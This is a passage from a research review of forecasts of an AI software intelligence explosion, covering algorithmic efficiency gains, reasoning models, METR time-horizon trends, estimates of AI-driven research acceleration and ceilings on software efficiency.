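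Chen and colleagues took the most care over this. They fitted a separate training recipe for each design, then tested the resulting curve by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit. Its loss matched the curve's prediction. This is good evidence that a change within the Transformer family can alter the slope, which researchers had generally doubted. But the effect is small: they project a gain of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the advantage grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 140% for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If a takeoff model treats the gain within the Transformer family as constant over four orders of magnitude of compute, it will be off by a factor of about 1.5, which is tolerable, but doing the same for the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer causes an error of more than a factor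 of 30.

### Data at a fixed scale

These comparisons all hold the training data fixed, though data may matter more than model design. Dwarkesh's 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combines model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, at budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

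Used together, the newest recipe and data improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year. This is about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold expected from the separate gains, so here too the gains overlap. Efficiency doubled every 18 months, compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues inferred. This measurement is more relevant to a takeoff model that holds compute fixed, although it covers only public recipes and not any that the leading laboratories keep private.

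The experiment may also exaggerate the role of data at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully selected text than large models, which can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Dwarkesh suggests that newer designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down. A compute-equivalent gain measured at $10^{19}$ FLOP does not include this benefit.

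### Rapid progress on fixed compute

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) draws on published results and tests on one small GPT-2-style model to conclude that a software intelligence explosion looks less likely if the biggest advances need large amounts of compute. Josephson, who also co-wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimates that compute-dependent advances supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and argues that laboratories need large experiments to find and confirm them. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments now run at frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years earlier.

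The Transformer is evidence for Davidson's view. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, and saw both the Transformer's advantage and its steeper scaling slope. Other advances are harder to recognise in small experiments. Multi-query attention looked harmful in the smallest test, and Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale.

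Forethought shows that the same finding, that algorithms improved less at constant compute than the old estimates implied, can support a forecast of either slower or faster progress. It supports slower progress if the future resembles the past, as it probably will. The case for faster progress is that the future may differ, because each level of compute may make it possible to use new algorithms that are useless below it. If AI takes over research after training runs have reached $10^{32}$ FLOP, it may find many good algorithms that nobody could explore at $10^{27}$. Discoveries made later also bring larger immediate gains. On the fitted slopes, the gain from the Transformer was about 8-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and would be more than a thousandfold at $10^{22}$.

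The first argument rests on rough measurements, but the second has none to support it, and the unexplored methods could just as well include few good ones. The second argument is therefore a better reason to widen a forecast than to raise its median. It also implies that the outcome depends on when a laboratory automates research, because one that does so just after a large build-up of compute has more unexplored methods to find than one that has worked at the same scale for years.

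Epoch AI's author now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out. Two considerations make an explosion more likely. The author's best guess is that recent software progress has been about tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold rate behind some estimates of $r$, and correcting for this would raise $r$ several times over. Also, if much of the progress came from data, automated researchers might speed it up considerably, because, as Greenblatt points out, they could simply train models on different data and see which performed best.

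None of these experiments tested reinforcement learning, which drove much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before rewards can reinforce anything, and the performance of small models trained this way levels off far below that of large ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. This would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those used in training.

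## Observed trends since reasoning models appeared

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and other developers released their own within months. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was a qualitative change in training, though not a change of paradigm, and its fairly clear date makes it a useful test case. If such a change acts as a uniform multiplier, capability should jump once and then rise at the old pace. If it improves how performance scales, progress should stay faster. It might also help with only some tasks, in which case the observed trend depends on the benchmark.

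### What reasoning was worth in compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. GPT-4o is probably the model that OpenAI turned into o1, and the extra training probably added less than 20% to its compute. The method has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts pretraining compute into a benchmark score, using a family of models such as the GPT series.
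2. Find the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide this by the compute that went into the model without reasoning training.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 shows a gain of about 9x. Ho and Berg also used two sets of competition mathematics problems and compared two Claude models in the same way. The gains range from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x, which is one order of magnitude (OOM), or about a year's growth in effective compute at the recent pace.

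Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. Each accounted for roughly half of the total, measured in OOMs. Training is done once, but extended thinking uses extra compute on every answer because the model writes 10 to 20 times as much text. Counting the whole factor of ten as software efficiency leaves out this extra compute. The omission matters most in a model like Forethought's, where the result depends heavily on how many AI workers fit on a fixed stock of chips.

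The estimate could be off in either direction. Later GPT models also had better algorithms, so some of the gains that the fitted curve attributes to compute came from algorithms instead. The curve is therefore probably too steep, which makes the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was. The Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet differs from 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, so any other improvements would make the gain look larger than it was. For the largest gains, Ho and Berg acknowledge that the matching pretraining run may not be possible, because there isn't enough text to train a model several OOMs larger than today's. The multiplier could then be read off the fitted curve, but nobody could test it. This gives some support to the view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that efficiency doesn't really capture reasoning training.

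An average of 10 also hides large differences between tasks. With a long thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on one of the mathematics tests as on GPQA. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, reasoning made essentially no difference. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. That can't be the full explanation, because reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, so the share of ordinary work that benefited may be well below nine tenths.

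### A jump or a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a break in four measures of capability. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and scored them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. For three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On each measure taken alone, however, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, and the data cannot rule out a gradual speed-up with no break.

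The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. But the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that growth in its index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This was five months before o1 was available, which may be because the analysis fitted two joined lines, and these cannot represent a jump. If the index had risen by 8 points a year until September, jumped by 3 points and then risen by 15 a year, the later line extended backward would meet the earlier one in April. Other changes earlier in 2024 could also explain the date.

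METR's series shows the slope more clearly than the jump. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon comes from a curve fitted to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Understanding AI lists the horizons of several leading models at 50% reliability, from which the doubling times in the last column follow:

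| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | about 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 3 months |

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. At that pace, a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 would grow to 32 minutes by December 2024, so o1 was only slightly above the old trend, and the faster growth came afterwards. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025. Developers expanded it greatly, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate and included no very large jumps.

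For the period since 2023, more recent fits agree on a doubling time of roughly four months. Poleg, using METR's data up to April 2026, gives 129 days for that period and 188 days for the whole series. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days for the 129-day figure. A doubling every 129 days multiplies the time horizon by about 7 in a year, compared with about 4 for a doubling every 188 days.

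These doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time could also change if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

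Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range. Measured by difficulty, progress before o1 was slower than it appears in the table, and the acceleration since then is larger.

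### Tasks that depend on judgement

METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results from an updated set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

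The gap is also wide inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Some difference in level is expected, because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. The difference in growth rates is a bigger problem for a takeoff model, because AI research is the work that the model has to forecast.

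### Why a trend cannot identify its cause

Suppose an index rises by $k$ points for each OOM of effective compute. Then

$$\text{points per year} = k \times (g_C + g_S)$$

where $g_C$ and $g_S$ are the yearly growth of physical compute and of software efficiency, both in OOMs. A design that scales better has a larger $k$. Faster spending raises $g_C$, and more researchers or better data raise $g_S$. If the index first rose by 8 points a year with $k = 8$ and 1 OOM of growth, a later pace of 15 could mean that $k$ is now 15. It could equally mean that $k$ is still 8 and effective compute grows by 1.9 OOMs a year. The benchmark series is identical in both cases, but the forecasts differ. If growth in effective compute returns to 1 OOM a year, the pace stays at 15 points in the first case and falls back to 8 in the second.

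Separating the two would require figures for the compute used in each stage of training, and Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training to estimate a trend. The missing data matter because reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Progress on the tasks it trains for may then be very fast for a year or two, but once reinforcement learning takes up half of training compute, it can grow no faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things is true: the fast pace is temporary and will slow markedly in 2026 or 2027, AI could saturate the benchmarks without reaching human level, or human-level AI is on track for the late 2020s. The same uncertainty applies to single models. Todd, in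 *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain.

The timing does little to show which change caused the trends, because over the same few months developers began to train more with reinforcement learning, let models produce long chains of reasoning, and spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI therefore treats "reasoning" as a label for a cluster of changes.

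Estimates of software progress are too imprecise to show whether the trend changed when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's 2026 review puts an 80% interval of 2 to 50 around the guess of tenfold progress a year, and the ranges around published estimates run from 1.1 to 300. Some comparisons of individual models give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, a model of similar ability, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million.

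Even the central guess of tenfold progress a year is hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The models are almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later one about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's reviewer attributes much of the difference to scale-dependent gains and better data. Data seems the more likely explanation for the most recent progress, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Dwarkesh's experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this for pretraining. It found that the gain from newer text collections was equivalent to about three times as much compute as the gain from newer model recipes.

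Something similar may be true of reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for training models on tasks with reinforcement learning. More and better environments could steepen a benchmark trend for years without a change in the models' basic design. They would also help most on the tasks they cover, which is consistent with the uneven gains.

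### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration followed in late 2025, and outsiders have studied its causes more closely than those of the first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, including interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so the doubling comes on top of most of the speed-up that Epoch AI measured.

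The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier pace of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

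The apparent shape of the trend depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. The internal models made available for METR's analysis make that reading hard to maintain.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's contribution to research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR saw the compute figures, so its conclusion goes further than any public benchmark trend can. However, METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check its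 reasoning.

Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out what a doubling of the rate of progress would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of progress, with hardware supplying the rest, or 2.5 times as fast if it normally supplies two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's guess to a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at a factor of about 12.

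The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence and each step of the calculation has a wide margin of error. If METR is right about the cause, the result is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

METR measured the speed of progress with an index built from benchmark scores. The index rises in the same way whether researchers tune existing methods, build better training environments or replace the basic design. Cotra's calculation likewise treats every discovery as a multiplier on compute. If an unusually good new design had produced part of the doubling, AI would have needed to supply less extra labour than Cotra infers, but the index would be the same.

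Whether automated research will leave the paradigm depends partly on what kind of work that takes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research mostly rewards persistence and the ability to connect known ideas, which current systems have already shown in mathematics. Patel's example is the Transformer. Many researchers had seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the architecture two years earlier. Patel also quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. The failed evaluation designs in METR's November tests support Ord's objection, although designing an evaluation is a different skill from finding a learning algorithm. The Transformer was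 also discovered within deep learning, so the example suggests that AI could find the next big improvement to neural networks sooner than people would, but it is weaker evidence that AI could find a replacement for neural networks.

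## Estimates of how efficient AI software can become

If AI takes over AI research, how far it can improve without new chips depends on how much better its software can become. Forethought defines the effective limits of software as the best performance that any software could get out of given hardware. Nobody has measured these limits. Published estimates of the remaining room for improvement range from less than one order of magnitude (OOM) to 16 OOMs, partly because they describe different kinds of limit.

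### How a ceiling works in the model

Without a ceiling, any model in which the returns to software research, $r$, stay above 1 produces infinitely good software by a fixed date. Forethought therefore lowers $r$ in a straight line to zero. If $r$ starts at $r_0$ and the ceiling is $N$ doublings away, then after $n$ doublings

$$r_n = r_0\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

Progress stops accelerating when $r_n$ reaches 1, which happens after a share $1 - 1/r_0$ of the distance to the ceiling has been covered. In the median case, this is after 1 OOM if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away, and after 2.7 OOMs if it is 16 OOMs away. With Forethought's highest value of $r_0$, 3.6, the share is 72%.

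In the median case, the position of the ceiling matters less than one might expect. If the first doubling takes 11 days, software improves by 3.7 OOMs in the first year under a ceiling of 6 OOMs, and by 5.8 under a ceiling of 16. (Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, so 1 OOM of efficiency is about 6.6 doublings.)

The shape of the decline in $r$ matters more. If the ceiling is 12 OOMs away and $r$ stays at 1.2 until software is within 1 OOM of it, software improves by 11 OOMs in about ten months, compared with 4.6 OOMs if $r$ falls in a straight line. Forethought concludes that ten years of progress can fit into one only if the ceiling is distant and returns stay favourable until software is close to it.

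### The distance to human learning

No theory gives the effective limits, so Forethought starts from the human brain, the only system known to have learned to do AI research. The calculation has three steps:

1. The brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and 30 years is about $10^{9}$ seconds. Becoming an expert therefore takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP.
2. Suppose that training the first AI to automate AI research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP. This is a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest developer to be able to use by the end of the decade.
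3. Suppose that this AI, once trained, does as much research per FLOP as a human expert. The two then differ only in the cost of learning, and the AI is 4 OOMs less efficient.

The third step is consistent with the rest of the model. A company that runs its AI on $10^{21}$ FLOP per second would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would give a company with 1,000 researchers the equivalent of 900,000, which is close to that figure.

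Forethought widens the gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs. *Astral Codex Ten*'s review *Biological Anchors* describes several uncertainties in estimates of the brain's computation, of about an OOM each. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, human learning takes $10^{25}$ FLOP and the gap shrinks to 3 OOMs.

### Gains beyond the brain

Human learning isn't the best possible either. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it and guesses how much each is worth:

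| Possible improvement | Reason to expect a gain | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The brain has far more connections than experiences to train them on | 10 to 100,000 |
| More relevant data | Experts spend only part of their lives learning their subject | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | AI could learn from excellent teaching and superhuman examples | 3 to 300 |
| Fewer physical constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and each connection learns only from its neighbours | 3 to 100 |
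| The best human traits combined | People differ widely in ability | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome holds only about $10^{9}$ bits | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination | Copies of an AI could share internal states instead of using language | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends gives $10 \times 3^6$, or about 7,300, which is roughly 4 OOMs. Multiplying the high ends gives $9 \times 10^{13}$, or 14 OOMs. Forethought considers 14 OOMs extremely high and suspects that some gains appear under more than one heading, so it cuts the upper figure to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

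The first row, which has the widest range, is based on the Chinchilla scaling laws for today's AI, which recommend about 20 data points for each parameter. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, and at one data point per second it receives only $10^{9}$ in 30 years, 2 million times fewer than the laws recommend. If the same laws applied to the brain, a smaller network with more data could match it with 4.5 OOMs less compute. But researchers fitted those laws to language models, and one data point per second is a convention; at a hundred per second, the shortfall would be a hundred times smaller.

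Forethought also corrects for double counting only at the top of its range. The low end multiplies the same seven gains, so removing two factors of 3 as duplicates would lower it by about 1 OOM. But all seven gains are unlikely to be at their low ends together. If they were independent, with every OOM within each range equally likely, their product would centre on 9 OOMs and usually fall between about 6.5 and 11. Forethought's range of 4 to 10 is therefore reasonable only if the gains overlap a good deal. They may well overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements to a Transformer together, efficiency fell much less than the separate results implied.

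Past progress gives little support for gains this large. Forethought cites a 2-OOM improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years, and knows of no measured gain over any period that is much larger. The limit could still be far higher, since human researchers had only a few years to look for improvements. But most of the factors in the table are guesses, so their product is no more reliable than they are.

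### More capability or less compute

Forethought's limits are on how much AI capability can increase at fixed compute. With 16 OOMs of improvement, a training run of $10^{28}$ FLOP would produce an AI that the original software would need $10^{44}$ FLOP to match, if it could match it at all.

The same 16 OOMs would be absurd as a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed capability, because the training run would then take only $10^{12}$ FLOP, which the brain performs in a thousandth of a second. A reduction of six OOMs would leave $10^{22}$ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the brain performs over a human lifetime of learning. That is at least imaginable, and close to Byrnes's guess for a brain-like design.

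The feedback loop depends partly on the downward limit, because more AI workers can run on the same chips if each needs less compute. Forethought estimates $r$ for efficiency gains alone at 1 to 2. It starts from 1.4, the figure for computer vision, and lowers it to about 1 because making training four times as efficient makes running the AI only two to four times as efficient. It then raises the estimate to account for other methods, such as removing unneeded parameters from a trained network. Efficiency gains could therefore be enough to start an acceleration, but they would run out sooner than gains in capability.

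### Cotra's caps on progress

Cotra's 2020 forecast also limits how far better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to train transformative AI. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, algorithmic progress in the forecast stops after about 45 years. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, so the total reduction is at most about 4 to 7 orders of magnitude.

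Cotra set a separate cap on hardware progress. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reports that Cotra expected the price of compute to level off after falling about 6 orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. Both caps affect the long-term forecast. If training needs as much compute as evolution used, the chance that somebody can afford it reaches 50% around 2090 and then stops rising.

These caps are measured from 2020, whereas Forethought measures from the first AI that automates research. The starting point matters because algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. At a threefold gain each year, software would reach a cap of 4 OOMs in about 2028 and a cap of 7 OOMs in about 2035. A forecaster who corrected Cotra's rate of progress but kept the cap would therefore predict that software stops improving around the time AI could take over the research.

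### Limits that come from scarce chips

Progress can also stall well below the effective limits because research needs more than better software. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model calculates research output from capital, labour and effective compute, which can only partly replace one another. Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold and multiply world output by about six. In software research, the equivalent of equipment is compute for experiments.

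Davidson still thought it more likely than not that software progress would accelerate after full automation, until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several OOMs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the acceleration could end much earlier, after less than 1 OOM of software progress. They use 0.7, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, because nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

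A simple calculation shows why this number is so restrictive. Let $L$ be research labour and $C$ compute for experiments, both measured relative to the time before automation and given equal weight. Research input is then

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-0.43} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{-0.43}\right)^{-2.33}$$

With an elasticity of 0.7 and compute fixed at 1, multiplying labour by 900 raises research input only 4.5-fold. Another tenfold increase in labour brings it to 4.8, and even unlimited labour brings it only to 5. Under Forethought's assumption that the elasticity is 1, the first two figures would be 30 and 95, and there would be no upper limit. At 0.7, better software soon adds almost nothing to the speed of research, while further improvements keep getting harder to find.

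Erdil and Barnett also note that experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They add that programming tools had already automated much research work without dramatically accelerating progress. This second point is much weaker now, because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

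Cotra guesses that AI supplies about ten times the labour and that software improves two to three times as fast as before. Ten times the labour would raise research input 2.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.7 and 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 1. The evidence is too rough to show which elasticity is right, and the two values give widely different results only once AI supplies hundreds of times as much labour.

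Time can limit research in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a robot factory that researchers have to improve over several rounds of finding, installing and testing changes. Extra workers can't remove those rounds, although better tools may later shorten them.

### What each estimate limits

The three numerical estimates answer different questions:

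| Estimate | Size | Counted from | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | At most 4 to 7 OOMs | 2020 | Reductions in the compute needed for transformative AI |
| Forethought | 6 to 16 OOMs | The first AI to automate AI research | The capability of any software on given hardware |
| Erdil and Barnett | Less than 1 OOM | The first AI to automate AI research | Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips |

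Forethought's limit covers more than learning systems, since one possible gain it includes is AI writing knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it. Erdil and Barnett's limit would change if a company bought more chips, regardless of how efficient the software could ultimately become. None of the three gives a limit for large neural networks trained by gradient descent, which is the one that matters for a change of paradigm.

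Current AI already has several of the advantages in Forethought's table. It trains on far more data than a person, reuses the same parameters across a network, and adjusts all of them together. Yet Forethought assumes that AI will still be about 4 OOMs less efficient than the brain when it automates research. If the brain's lack of data makes it 4.5 OOMs less efficient and AI has no such handicap, AI must be about 8.5 OOMs behind in other respects, such as its learning algorithm. Either there is much room for improvement, possibly by replacing gradient descent, or Forethought overestimates the value of extra data and its estimated limit on efficiency should be lower.

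The evidence about $r$ comes mostly from the present paradigm, so a forecast may need two ceilings on software efficiency, one for present methods and one for whatever replaces them.

### A near ceiling and a far one

To see how much this can matter, suppose present methods reach their limit 3 OOMs (about 20 doublings of software) after AI automates research, while a successor could reach 12 OOMs (about 80 doublings). Every case below starts with Forethought's median values, an $r$ of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes 11 days.

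| Case | OOMs gained after one year | OOMs gained after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One ceiling at 12 OOMs | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Ceiling at 3 OOMs, no successor | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Successor found after six months | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Successor found after one year | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Successor found after one year, with $r$ starting at 2.4 | 2.6 | 11.6 |

In the third and fourth rows, once the successor is found, research follows the path of the one-ceiling model from the level that software has reached. Finding the successor after a year halves the first year's progress but reduces total progress only slightly by the end of the second year, because progress under the far ceiling also slows down.

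In the last row, the successor paradigm has many easy improvements. Its first doubling again takes 11 days, but software then gains about 7.5 OOMs in four months. The fourth and fifth rows have the same two ceilings and discovery date. They differ only in the returns in the new paradigm, which nobody can measure before it exists.

The example may overstate progress under the near ceiling. Forethought lowers its estimate of $r$ from 1.7 to 1.2 because it expects software to use up about 3 of the 10 OOMs to its ceiling before AI automates research. If present methods reach their limit 3 OOMs after automation, software will already have used up half of the 6 OOMs they allow, and the same rule halves $r$ from 1.7 to 0.85. Progress would still be much faster than today because of the larger workforce, but it would slow down from the start and gain about 2 OOMs in the first year.

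### Evidence that could narrow the range

Progress in the early months of automated research would give little evidence of where the ceiling is. After three months, software in the example has gained 1.35 OOMs under the far ceiling and 1.26 under the near one. After six months, it has gained 2.9 and 2.1. Researchers might notice that difference, but by then present methods have used up two thirds of their room for improvement.

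Forecasters could instead measure whether returns are already falling. Starting from an $r$ of 1.7, Forethought's rule implies that $r$ falls by 0.17 for each OOM of progress if the ceiling is 10 OOMs away, and by 0.28 if it is 6 OOMs away. Current estimates of $r$ are far too imprecise to detect declines this small. Better estimates would also have to separate falling returns from a shortage of compute, because the two can look the same in the data.

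*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing what might block the feedback loop. For example, a laboratory could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their results. If teams with plenty of AI labour but few chips fell far behind, Erdil and Barnett's limit would be a more urgent concern than the distance to the effective limits.

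Other experiments could test the items in Forethought's table. Researchers could train networks on about as much experience as a person gets, to see how much performance depends on data quantity. They could also combine better data with better algorithms in a single training run, to see how much the gains overlap. Both experiments would mostly help estimate the lower part of the range, because they can measure only existing methods.

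If progress in AI software slowed within the present paradigm, that would be evidence that the paradigm is near its limit, but not that the final limit on efficiency is low. For example, the chess program Stockfish's progress before 2020 could not have shown how much further improvement neural networks would make possible.

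## Models that track more than one quantity

A single number for the level of software does not show whether the next improvement will be a small adjustment or a new design, so the discovery date in the example with a near and a far ceiling had to be set by hand. Two models from 2026 track the state of research in more detail. One separates what AI can do from how efficiently it does it, and the other separates easy discoveries from hard ones.

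### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts, as Chan and colleagues do, that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. A model with one stock of progress implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

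Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share $\alpha$, which is its capability. On those tasks, each unit of compute does $\nu$ units of work, which is AI's efficiency. Compute here means only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for training or experiments. With $Z$ units of compute, AI supplies as much labour as $X = \nu Z$ researchers, alongside $L$ human ones. If AI's share of all labour is at least as large as its share of tasks, research output is

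$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-\kappa} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-\kappa}\right]^{-1/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

Here $X/\alpha$ is the amount of AI labour for each task that AI can do, and $L/(1-\alpha)$ is the amount of human labour for each of the other tasks. Whichever is scarcer limits output, because $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If AI labour is too scarce for the tasks it can do, people also work on those tasks, and output is $L + X$.

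The table shows output for a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, using Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 for $\sigma$. All figures are in researchers' worth of work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 100,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 5,500 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 68,000 | 370,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, adding AI labour soon stops helping, because the half that humans must do becomes the bottleneck. Being able to do more of the tasks adds nothing when AI labour is equivalent to only 1,000 researchers, because AI then spreads the same labour over more tasks.

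To turn this into a forecast, Tadepalli makes both quantities depend on a level of technology $A$, which follows the usual growth law:

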